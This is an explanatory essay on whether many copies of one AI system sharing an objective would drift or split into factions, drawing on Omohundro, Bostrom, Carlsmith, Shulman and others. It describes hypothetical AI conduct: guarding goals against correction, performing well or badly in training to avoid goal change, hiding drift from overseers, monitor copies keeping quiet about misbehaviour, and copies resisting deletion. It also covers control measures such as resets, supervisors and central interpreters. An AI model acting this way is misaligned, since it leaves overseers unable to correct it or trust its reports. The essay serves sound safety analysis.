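# Would many copies of an AI given the same objective split into factions?

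## What copies share, and what would count as a split

A company that has trained one AI system can run thousands of copies of it at once and give them all the same objective. Whether the copies would stay united over months of work is an open question in AI safety. They might keep agreeing, change together, or split into rival camps, as churches and political movements have done. The answer matters partly because, if some copies check the work of others, the developer needs to know whose side the checkers would take.

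Suppose a regional authority starts a thousand copies of one AI system and instructs each to "preserve the river valley". Some copies, which track bird counts and water levels, come to read this as an order to protect the valley's wildlife. They plan to let the lower fields flood so that the marsh returns. Other copies, which handle leases and irrigation, come to read it as an order to protect the farms, and they plan higher embankments. Whether the population has split depends on what the copies had in common at the start and how much disagreement counts as a split.

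### What a copy consists of

The AIs considered here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text, with software around them that lets them use tools and act on a computer. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of such a program as layers of simple processing nodes with connections of varying strength between them. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and they normally stay fixed when people use the model afterwards. Each copy is a separate running session of the same weights, so a thousand copies can start with exactly the same learned knowledge and habits.

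A model's weights work on the text in its context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. This includes the operator's instructions, documents, messages, and the model's own earlier output. The window has a limited size and starts empty in each new session, so operators who want a copy to carry on from one day to the next add persistent memory, which consists of notes stored outside the model that software can put back into the context. Given a context, the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Sampling then picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

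Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, expresses most of this in two formulas. Copy *i* has a memory *hᵢ*, which covers its working context and any persistent notes. The chance that it takes action *a* is π(*a* | *hᵢ*; θ), where θ stands for the weights. After each round, an update rule combines the copy's old memory with new observations, messages from other copies and its own action to form its next memory. Only the memory has the subscript *i*, because all copies have the same weights, so any lasting difference between copies must lie in their memories.

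The installed objective is the goal that developers or operators give to every copy. In Ferreira's scheme, operators load it as text at the start, alongside everything else the copy reads. It can also enter through training, in which case it is part of θ.

### Why identical copies behave differently

Sampling is enough to produce disagreement. Put one question to all thousand copies while they are fresh: which matters more in this valley, the wildlife or the farmland? Say the model gives "wildlife" a probability of 0.55 and "farmland" 0.45. About 550 copies will name wildlife and 450 farmland. It would be a mistake to see two camps here. If the operator clears every context and asks again, each copy draws afresh, and about 495 of the thousand will contradict their own first answer. (These figures are invented; experiments on single agents have measured real ones.)

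Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how readily the sampling step takes less probable words. At zero, the step always takes the most probable word. Answers still vary in practice, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Because batch size depends on how busy the server is, the ranking of two words with nearly equal probabilities can change with the server's load. Every later word builds on the earlier ones, so one changed word can lead to a different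 plan.

Different inputs produce steadier differences than random sampling does. A copy whose context holds ten years of heron counts may lean towards wildlife every time the operator resamples its answer. If inputs are the only cause, swapping the files of two otherwise fresh copies should also swap their leanings.

Differences that come from accumulated history are harder to undo, because a copy's actions feed back into its memory. If a copy writes "priority: nesting grounds" in its notes, it will find that line there the next day, and the line will look much like part of its original instructions. A choice that came from random sampling in the first week can become settled policy by the tenth. Operators can remove such a difference with a reset, which replaces the long-running copy with a fresh one from a saved state, as long as they don't give the new copy the old notes.

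A fork is a copy whose weights have been trained further, separately from the original's. Suppose the authority trains some of its marsh copies further on records of their best work. If the operator then clears the memory of one fork and one ordinary copy and asks both the same question, they may assign different probabilities to the same answer, perhaps 0.9 for wildlife in the fork and 0.55 in the ordinary copy. Clearing the fork's memory doesn't undo its training, so the operator has to reload the old weights to get the original back. The change in behaviour may still be small, since a little further training may change behaviour less than a long and lopsided memory does.

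A fork does not have "parameter identity" with the original, which requires identical weights, but it does have "pretrain identity", which requires only that both models descend from the same initial training run. Hebbar and Shlegeris (2024) draw this distinction in *Different Senses in Which Two AIs Can Be "the Same"*. They keep the looser standard because models with a common training history may have similar internal concepts and, where training has gone wrong, similar unwanted goals. Both would make it easier for the models to coordinate.

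### Four meanings of "the same goal"

A developer who says that all the copies have the same goal may mean only that they have the same weights. Comparing the weight files can verify this exactly, but it shows little about what the copies pursue. Hebbar and Shlegeris imagine one model that plays red, blue and green in a game. Developers reward each colour's moves by that colour's own score, so the model learns to pursue three objectives with one set of weights, depending on which colour it is playing.

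The copies may instead share a written text, as in the valley, where every context contains the same four-word order to preserve it. The wording is again easy to compare, but it doesn't settle what to preserve when the marsh and the fields need the same land. A copy can also reinterpret its objective, keeping every word but changing what it takes the words to require. Some goals are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who reads them. For example, a thousand copies ordered to "keep your own sector green" share the same sentence, but each has a different aim.

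Developers often rely on copies behaving the same way in tests. The authority could give copies from both groups a hundred planning problems and find that they always make the same choices. But if none of the problems forces a choice between wildlife and farmland, the copies will disagree in the first drought, when there is only enough water for one or the other. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related failure in training, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. More tests help only if they include situations in which the possible goals conflict.

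Unity depends most on whether the copies want the same outcome, where "want" is shorthand for steering events towards it. If two copies have the same final goal, something each pursues for its own sake, then each should count the other's success as its own. The argument from goal-content integrity needs the copies to be the same in this sense. Goal-content integrity is the tendency of a goal-directed agent to protect its final goals from change, because it will serve them better if it keeps them. This kind of sameness is also the hardest to check. Comparing files can't reveal it, so an observer has to infer it from choices in which pursuing one outcome means giving up another.

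Copies that want the same outcome may still fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues call this miscoordination. For example, two copies may both want to restore the marsh, but one may drain a channel that the other has just filled.

### The Pando Problem

Saying that a population has split assumes that its members can be counted. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that this is far from obvious for AI systems. The title refers to Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Pando could be counted as 47,000 trees, because the other trunks stay standing when one is cut down, or as one organism of some 6,600 tons, because the trunks share roots and descent. The right count depends on what the person counting wants to know.

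An AI system offers at least as many candidates for what counts as the individual. It might be the participant in a single conversation, the model across all its conversations, or the family of successive models under one name. Kulveit adds the character that a model displays, which further training could probably recreate on different weights, and even the loose collective of all AI systems with similar training. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to a model or a piece of hardware. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, separates character from bearer, so the same recognisable character may appear in different bearers, and one bearer may survive a change of character. On that view, a copy that turns from herons to wheat may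 be the same individual with a new character.

If an authority shuts down the 400 copies most devoted to the farms, whether any self ends depends on how the self is defined. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines several possible selves for a model and states when each would end. If the self is the weights, nothing has ended, because the same weights still run elsewhere. If it is the running instance, 400 selves have ended, even if someone has saved their contexts. If it is the goal, it ends only when no system pursues that goal any longer, so the shutdown ended a self only if the 400 alone pursued theirs. Applying this last definition therefore requires knowing whether the copies had really divided.

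Kulveit's practical worry is about safety schemes that set AI systems against one another as players in a game, because the predictions of game theory depend on who the players are. Copies of one system might not really compete, even if they can't exchange messages. A copy that expects systems like itself to reason as it does can take its own choice as evidence of theirs, and many copies might act in concert on that basis. This argument weakens as the copies' contexts diverge. A copy in the marsh office, for example, has less reason to expect the same reasoning from a copy that has read only leases.

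The single running copy is the most workable unit for questions about division, because each copy has its own inputs and memory and can therefore come to disagree with the others. This leaves open how far the copies behave as one. In a comment on Hebbar and Shlegeris's post, a reader suggests looking at whether one AI cooperates with another in roughly the way it would cooperate with itself.

### From dispersion to open conflict

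Disagreement among copies can be mild or severe, and each degree calls for different evidence. Joint drift, in which most copies change in the same direction, is a separate outcome and can happen without a split.

| Outcome | In the river valley | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Copies rank wildlife and farmland differently | Different answers to the same questions, with or without groups |
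| Faction | Farm-minded copies help one another and put off requests from the rest | More agreement and more cooperation inside the group than across its edge |
| Schism | Farm-minded copies leave and start a valley programme of their own | A separate organisation, usually with a claim to the original purpose |
| Open conflict | One side keeps closing the sluices that the other opens | Deliberate efforts to make the other side fail |
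| Joint drift | Nearly every copy comes to read "valley" as "farms" | A gap between the present copies and a fresh one |

A simple measure of dispersion is the chance that two copies picked at random give different answers. If 550 copies favor wildlife and 450 favor farmland, that chance is about one half. This measure can't be used to tell whether the copies form groups. Even two clear clusters of opinion that stayed stable from week to week would not necessarily be factions, because copies that interpret the objective differently may still share data and carry out each other's requests.

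To identify a faction, an observer needs evidence about how copies cooperate as well as what they think. The copies' work can make the evidence about cooperation misleading. Marsh copies will exchange more messages with one another than with lease copies simply because they have marshes to discuss. A fair test holds the task constant by sending the same copy the same request for help, once from an ally and once from an outsider, and comparing the replies.

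Factions can fight for years inside one organisation without a schism, and a schism can be peaceful. Miscoordination can look like open conflict without any hostility, since copies may undo each other's work without knowing it. Telling the copies about the collision helps distinguish the two. Copies that want the same outcome then have every reason to stop, whereas opponents who want a sluice shut may lock it when they learn that other copies keep opening it.

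Joint drift is the easiest of these outcomes to miss, because the copies agree with one another. Suppose 450 of the thousand copies name farmland at the start, and 950 do after a year. The chance that two random copies disagree has fallen from about one half to under one tenth, even though the population has moved a long way from where it began. Asking the copies to check one another would turn up almost nothing. The operators need an outside comparison, such as the copies' first-day answers or a fresh copy from the saved state with none of the year's notes. If they have trained all the copies further in the meantime, that fresh copy has to run on the old weights.

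## The argument that copies would protect a common goal

The argument from goal-content integrity implies that the copies would not drift, either as a group or away from each other. If a thousand copies have the same final goal, each should try to preserve it and want the others to keep it too. The argument was originally about single agents, and it predates large teams of language models by years. Applying it to a population requires further assumptions, and some of them look doubtful for the copies that developers run today.

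### Why an agent would guard its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers counteract the tendency. He describes goals with a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains the reasoning. A system that can rewrite its own software can benefit from a single improvement for the rest of its existence, but a rewrite that accidentally alters its goals does damage for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself, write out exactly what its goals are and protect them. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, and it then works against everything it used to value.

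Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a version that applies even to agents that never touch their own code. It has four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. What the agent does in the future will depend on the goals it has then.
3. It is therefore more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future.
4. So it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal.

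Suppose one copy in the river valley has the final goal of restoring as much marsh as possible, and it can restore one hectare a day. If it keeps that goal for the next hundred days, it will restore a hundred hectares. If somebody edits it on the tenth day so that it favors the farms instead, it will restore only ten. The copy judges both futures by the goal it has today, so it prefers to keep that goal, even though the edited copy would be content with its embankments.

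Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An agent constantly drops and replaces subgoals as it learns. If the copy discovers that the river is polluted and gives up its plan to flood the lower fields, it still has the same final goal.

This restriction greatly limits how well the argument applies to installed objectives. The copy's final goal might be to preserve the river valley, whatever that turns out to mean. Then "restore the marsh" is only its current belief about what the goal requires, and goal-content integrity gives no reason to protect a belief. Bostrom similarly suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are and want to be able to revise their beliefs about them. Two copies in this position could both keep their final goal intact for a year and end up with one flooding the fields while the other banks them up.

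For people, survival seems more basic than keeping their goals, but Bostrom thinks this is because survival is usually one of their final goals. A software agent with exact duplicates has less need to preserve any particular copy. Such agents might also swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities, until the population was more like a "functional soup" than a society. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it might be better to tell them apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies, memories or abilities.

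That gives one answer to the counting problem that the Pando grove illustrates. A thousand copies with one final goal make a single thread. A copy whose goal changes leaves the thread, even though its weights match the other copies', and a fork stays in it if its goal survives the extra training. But counting this way can't predict whether the population will split, because it only redescribes a split as one thread becoming two.

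### When an agent would change its own goal

Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. Each has a different effect in a population.

One is social signalling, where an agent may gain by altering goals that others can see. Bostrom's example is an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its commitments. It might make keeping them a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a variant in which an agent changes its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and shows the change to potential attackers to deter them.

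*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception, suggesting that AI systems in highly competitive settings might converge on nearly the same utility function, one that helps them get favourable treatment from other agents. Among copies, that would be joint drift. But this assumes that the copies all deal with much the same partners. Copies that negotiate leases all day might gain from a sincere commitment to the farmers' interests, while copies that work with conservation groups might gain from a different commitment.

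Social preferences give an agent another reason to change its goals, because it may want to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. Those others are most obviously its operators, but they could also be other copies. If copies that favor marshes share their data only with copies that want the same thing, an undecided copy has a reason to adopt their goal. This would make each group more uniform and increase the differences between groups.

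An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Copies with this goal would expect and welcome changes to their values, and would probably change in the same direction. Omohundro gives a stranger example, a utility function that measures how long the system's stored utility function has the value zero. The system would best satisfy it by overwriting the stored function with zero. He doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

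The last exception, which concerns storage, may matter most where copies divide up the work. If part of a utility function takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete it. For a single agent, this only saves some space. In the valley, though, the lease copies hardly ever make decisions about herons, and the marsh copies hardly ever make decisions about rents, so each group could delete the part it doesn't use. The two groups would then no longer have the same goal. Omohundro considers this case unlikely, and a language model has no stored utility function to trim. But when a copy condenses its instructions to fit more work into its context window, it may leave out parts it hasn't needed lately.

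In a footnote, Bostrom adds a reason copies might stay united. As in Kulveit's argument, an agent may take its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might adopt the goal of caring about the others, because doing so is evidence that they will do the same. Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result without changing its goals, by acting at each moment as if it had changed them.

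### Objections to the argument about single agents

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) starts from the idea that an agent is instrumentally irrational only when it fails to take a means that one of its goals requires. In an example from a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to serve a goal she had at the time.

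A critic in the discussion responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

The disagreement becomes clearer with two formulas that another participant uses. Let *sₜ* be the state of the world at time *t*, let *V₀* be the agent's valuation of states today, and let *Vₜ* be its valuation at time *t*. One kind of agent chooses whatever maximises

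E[Σₜ *V₀*(*sₜ*)],

the expected total value of all future states by today's standard. The other kind maximises

E[Σₜ *Vₜ*(*sₜ*)],

in which each future state counts by whatever standard the agent has when it arrives. An agent of the first kind guards its goals, as Marian's critic expects. An agent of the second kind would do best to swap its goal immediately for something very easy. In the valley, it could rewrite "preserve the valley" as "let there be a valley" and score full marks for ever.

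Southan and colleagues did not set out to show that AI systems will abandon their goals. In the discussion, one of them accepts that a system might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. This makes goal preservation a question of engineering rather than logic. Whether a copy protects its goal depends on how it evaluates futures in which its goal is different, and two developers could give the same written objective to systems that evaluate those futures differently.

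Another difficulty is that agents usually have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in the parallel argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves: even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the whole set. The argument for goal preservation has the same gap. Besides caring about the valley, the copies have probably learned to follow their operators' instructions. If the authority tells them to put the farms first from now on, guarding the old goal serves their concern for the valley but violates the instruction. Copies that weigh these two aims slightly differently could split over whether to obey.

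Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tests the theory from four directions and judges the resulting criticisms "far from conclusive". He thinks they do show that the theory's predictions are tentative, but he knows of no other framework for making such predictions. One challenge concerns goals that refer to themselves, such as Omohundro's self-erasing utility function. Another comes from Tegmark (2014), whose *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* argues that if everything is ultimately an arrangement of particles, giving an AI a lasting friendly goal may be even harder than it looks, because a goal stated in everyday terms may not carry over into a description of particles.

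Häggström's third challenge is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. A sufficiently intelligent system might discover these truths and change its final goals to fit them. Copies that did so would presumably all move towards the same truths, so their goals would change together and they would not split into factions. Bostrom had already replied to the general worry by arguing that a system could be superb at working out how to achieve its goals and still lack whatever ability it needs to grasp moral facts or be moved by them.

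A more serious problem for claims about copies is that human motivation is messy, and people don't reliably behave as the theory predicts. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that some people don't want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, and that many reject high-powered careers. If the theory holds for AI systems, either they will differ from these people or people would start to fit it once they became superintelligent. Bostrom himself describes people accepting a new final goal in advance when they decide to have a child. They expect to come to value the child for its own sake, although they may not particularly value it yet.

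According to The Ethics Blog (2022), the philosopher Totschnig goes further and argues that a future AI may well revise its ultimate goals as it comes to understand the world in general, not just one domain. The post suggests he may be projecting a human self-image onto machines. That objection is fair for the chess robots in Omohundro's talk but weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing and their goals, if they have any, are encoded in the same weights and text as their skills and beliefs.

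### From one agent to a thousand copies

Even if the argument holds for a single agent over time, it needs further conditions to hold for many copies at once. One is that the goal must not be indexical, meaning defined by reference to the agent that holds it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* notes that an agent guarding its goal does not need to regard the future agents who share it as itself, as long as they push for the same outcomes. If the agent instead reasons that "I myself" must survive, the argument depends on which future agents it counts as itself. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that software copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness.

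Copies would behave very differently if their goal were purely about the world. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, the weaker of which may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. A marsh copy with such a goal would accept a reset if the fresh copy were as good at restoring marshes. It might even ask for a reset if it suspected that its own notes had misled it.

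To ask for one, the copy would have to notice that something had changed, which may be hard. Carlsmith examines the related problem of whether a model can protect its goals from its own training. A model with long-term goals might perform well in training just so that training doesn't change those goals. In one version of this idea, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis, the model's goals then stop changing altogether, because it is already aiming for a high score and training can only improve its skills.

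Carlsmith doubts this and explains why with a thought experiment. A trillionaire offers a long-lived altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in a desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, reinforcing whatever led to better stacking and weakening whatever led to worse. The altruist plans to stack as well as possible so that the machine won't change the altruist's values. Carlsmith thinks the altruist will more likely emerge with a love of fine brickwork and a visceral disgust at bricks out of place. Habits of attention, tastes and impulses are part of both a person's skills and their values, so the machine can't easily improve the skills without changing the values. If Carlsmith is right, an authority that trains a fork to be better at marsh work should expect it to care more about marshes too.

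Goals could also drift when they are cleanly separate from skills. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that many different long-term goals would lead a model to perform equally well in training. A model that cooperates with training so that it can make paperclips later gets the same scores as one that cooperates so that it can make staples, so training that responds only to performance does nothing to preserve the paperclip goal. Two forks could therefore go through separate training, end up with different final goals and still get identical results on every test.

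A model might tolerate small changes to its goal. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip maximiser whose successor wants only blue paperclips and must therefore use some resources on paint. The first model could reasonably accept this loss, because blue paperclips are still paperclips. He also finds it fairly plausible that agents whose goals routinely change need some tolerance for such changes to get anything done. But small losses can add up. Suppose each update loses 5% of what the previous version valued, and each version considers this acceptable. If the losses compound, the version after twenty updates delivers only about 36% of what the original wanted (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Two forks could end up far apart in the same way if their updates went in different directions.

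To keep its goal exactly the same during training, a model might try what Carlsmith calls an introspective method. It would check whether its goal had changed and, if so, deliberately perform badly so that training steered away from the change. The model would need access to its own goals and the ability to notice tiny changes in them, which Carlsmith thinks would be pretty hard for models that are not wildly superhuman. Copies with fixed weights have an easier task because only their text changes. But a copy checking whether its notes have biased it has to read them with the rest of its memory in view, and all of that memory may have the same bias.

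The copies also need to be able to tell whether they still share the same goal. Asking isn't enough, because any copy can say that its goal is to preserve the river valley. A copy whose goal has drifted also has a reason to hide the change, since it now wants to protect the new goal and admitting the change would invite correction.

If copies can't verify one another's goals, the argument for unity can become an argument for conflict. A copy that favors the marsh has reason to guard its goal, because changing it would lead to less marsh. It has much the same reason to work around a copy that has come to favor the farms, and that copy can reason the same way about the farms. Agents that guard their goals will guard whatever goals they have when they start. This keeps the copies united if they start before they diverge, but makes their differences permanent if they start afterwards.

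### Superorganisms of copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a particular human brain in software. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His argument doesn't rely on the copies to guard their own goals.

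Part of his case is economic. A person's productivity varies greatly with fatigue, boredom and distraction, so an owner could save an emulation at its most productive, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy when the job was done. He estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. The owner could also put thousands of copies through different kinds of schooling, keep the most successful as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would agree to such a scheme, whereas emulations that wanted to go on living would try to escape it.

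The same techniques would keep the copies loyal. Shulman proposes exhaustively testing copies of a saved emulation, using psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of their software, to learn what the saved state is committed to. He accepts that copies' values could later change as their experiences diverged, so each would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy from the same saved state. He describes an army, bureaucracy and police force staffed this way, all ideologically uniform because no member works long enough for its values to drift.

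Shulman thinks some human minds would agree to be replaced so often, either because of their views about personal identity or because they put a cause above their own lives. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. He adds that an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would still want them to care about one another. If A creates B and C and values them equally, A gets more of what it wants when B and C value each other equally too.

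The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In his reading, Shulman treats a mind's values as a small file that takes almost no effort to copy into every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. When the parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with everything else, and finding and removing the differences might take considerable effort.

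He also points to a trade-off between uniformity and skill. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, the organisation may lose much of its ability to innovate. If it lets copies specialise, it may have no easy way to merge them back into one mind that keeps everything they have learned. The copy that is best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a copy that specialises in it. In the valley, the authority could keep all thousand copies alike by resetting them every night, but then no copy would gain a season's experience with the lease files.

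Hanson's third objection is that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly. Shared values are also not always necessary, since people with different values coordinate fairly well through property rights, contracts and trade, and emulations could use the same methods. He observes that successful species and organisations often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale, as in a team or a firm, but much less across a nation or the world.

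He concedes that copies of one intensely trained emulation, all doing a similar range of tasks, would share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. But he disputes that this would hold at the scale of a civilisation.

For language models, the evidence favours Shulman on some points and Hanson on others. The saved state Shulman describes already exists as the original weights, and no one needs to find a mind willing to be deleted. Hanson's objections apply to what the copies learn afterwards. An operator can pool the notes of two specialists, but a copy that reads both sets may still judge differently from either specialist, and whoever checks the notes for a change of values has to understand the work. Testing the saved state thoroughly, as Shulman proposes, gives little assurance about a copy with six months of notes.

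### Resets, supervision and a central interpreter

Shulman returned to the problem thirteen years later in *AGI and Lock-in*, written with Finnveden and Riedel. The paper argues that a sufficiently determined and wealthy institution could feasibly pursue the same values for millions of years if it were run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It does not claim that this is likely.

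Preserving a description of the values is the easy part. An institution can store the same data in several places and use the version that most copies agree on, which makes errors from random damage rare. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, since at least two must fail, and to about 1 in 100,000 with five. More efficient error-correcting codes do better still, and similar methods can correct errors during a computation. These methods assume that faults are largely independent. A meteor strike could damage all the copies in one place, so the institution should also keep them far apart.

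Error correction guarantees that a program runs exactly as written, but Finnveden and colleagues stress that it can't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, some of that learning might shift them. A copy in the lease office could store every byte perfectly and still come to read "valley" as "farms" because of what it had learned.

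They therefore add several precautions. The institution can frequently reset systems to a well-tested state. If a task requires too much background knowledge for frequent resets, systems that know less about it can supervise the work. These supervisors might not follow every decision, but they could stop the catastrophic ones. For an important or unfamiliar question, the institution can start several fresh copies from the original state, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. If their verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something other than the original values is influencing it.

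The institution can also have many systems judge a question separately and take the majority vote. Finnveden and colleagues recommend this for drift that is effectively random. If each of a thousand copies has an independent one-in-ten chance of having drifted, the majority will almost certainly be sound. But if all of them read the same misleading report and it changed the minds of 600, the vote will confirm the mistake. Using fresh copies may not help, since they may also need to read the report to judge the case.

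Supervisors also need a standard to compare the copies with. Every supervisor could learn the institution's goal thoroughly and check that the others still have it. Alternatively, a central interpreter could decide what the goal requires, and supervisors would check only that each copy intends to do what the interpreter wants. For complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer the central interpreter, as long as communication is fast enough.

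One reason they give is that an institution with a single interpreter can devote substantial resources to getting the interpretation right. Supervision also becomes simpler, because supervisors need to check only whether a copy knows roughly what the interpreter would say and whether it intends to act accordingly. The interpreter's actual answers provide a clear test of that knowledge. In an unfamiliar case, a copy that relies on the interpreter will ask for guidance, whereas a copy with its own slightly imperfect version of the goal might go ahead without asking.

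The reason most relevant to factions is that a central interpreter can make a judgement call that every copy follows when the goal is truly ambiguous, such as when the marsh and the farms need the same land. If each part of the system keeps its own version of the values instead, those versions are more likely to diverge slightly, and the resulting conflict could do far more harm than an imperfect ruling.

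This makes the interpreter a single point of failure. If it comes to favour the farms, a thousand obedient copies will favour them the next day, and no disagreement among the copies will warn the operators. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling. This would give some protection against one bad interpreter, but the panel's members could still split or drift in the same direction. They must also learn the most about new and difficult cases, so they face much of the risk that the arrangement was supposed to remove.

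An institution that feared drift enough could also keep its systems away from troubling arguments, or even halt philosophical and technological progress so that no case arose that the original values had not already settled. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an incoherent set of values could survive indefinitely this way. They also warn that some of their methods, such as constant resets, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds, and possibly to AI systems as well. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to, though they admit they can't identify and rule out every source.

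A central interpreter works only if the copies' goal is to follow it. A copy whose final goal is the marsh itself has a strong reason to ignore a ruling in favour of the farms, and goal-content integrity would make it harder to persuade. The authority would have to make the copies defer to the interpreter from the beginning, before any of them had formed its own interpretation. It would then be relying on the interpreter to decide correctly what should happen in the valley, because none of the copies would have a goal that gave them reason to object.

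## Ways one objective could divide its holders

Without a central interpreter, each copy has to work out for itself what "preserve the river valley" requires. The thousand copies could then divide even if none of them abandons its goal. They may have had different goals from the start, they may come to understand the same goal differently, or they may fully agree on the goal and still interfere with each other. Several of these possibilities, though, would more easily lead the copies to drift together than to split into factions.

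### Goals that refer to their holder

An indexical goal, meaning one that refers to whoever holds it, divides copies as soon as they exist, as a comment on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* shows. In the comment's example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. Afterwards, the chooser is also an egoist, so it takes the one unit for itself. The original egoist therefore has a reason to change its goal before it is copied. This suggests that selfish agents might remove the source of conflict themselves, but a language model may not get the chance, because developers decide when to copy it.

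A system could acquire an indexical goal without anyone writing a selfish instruction. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how training might produce one. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so a model might learn to want a high score for its current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. If developers assign one copy of such a model to monitor another, it will probably report misbehaviour, since it gains nothing by hiding it. A copy that instead wants its weights to stay in use might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw the weights that both copies run on.

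Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an AI should treat identity as a matter of degree. It would value the wellbeing *w* of each being *i* in proportion to its connectedness *c*, the fraction of the AI's own identity pattern that the being carries:

S = Σᵢ *c*(*i*) · *w*(*i*)

In the simplest version, the pattern is made up of independent pieces of information, and all the carriers of a piece split the credit for it equally. Two copies are highly connected just after they separate and become less connected as each forms its own memories.

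The effect is large when there are many copies. Suppose each of a thousand copies shares 100 units of information with all the others and has 100 units of its own. Each gets a thousandth of the credit for the shared part, or 0.1 units. A copy's connectedness to itself is then 100.1/200, about 0.5, while its connectedness to any other copy is 0.1/200, or 0.0005. It would value its own wellbeing about a thousand times as much as another copy's, and about as much as that of the other 999 combined. Hendrycks notes that merging or deleting temporary copies early prevents separate identities from forming, but that copies with enough history of their own may have a reason to resist.

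All this assumes that language models acquire indexical goals, which is uncertain. In a comment on similar arguments, Meinke points out that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, may instead favour goals that refer to something in the real world. What a model counts as itself also seems adjustable. Hao and Ho found that whether a model prefers more copies of itself depends on what it has been told it is. Even if all the copies were selfish, they would be a thousand separate parties. To become factions, some of them would need a common interest that the rest did not share, such as one office's computing budget.

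### Concepts that change as a copy learns

A goal that refers only to the outside world can still lose its meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its ontology, its model of what exists. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

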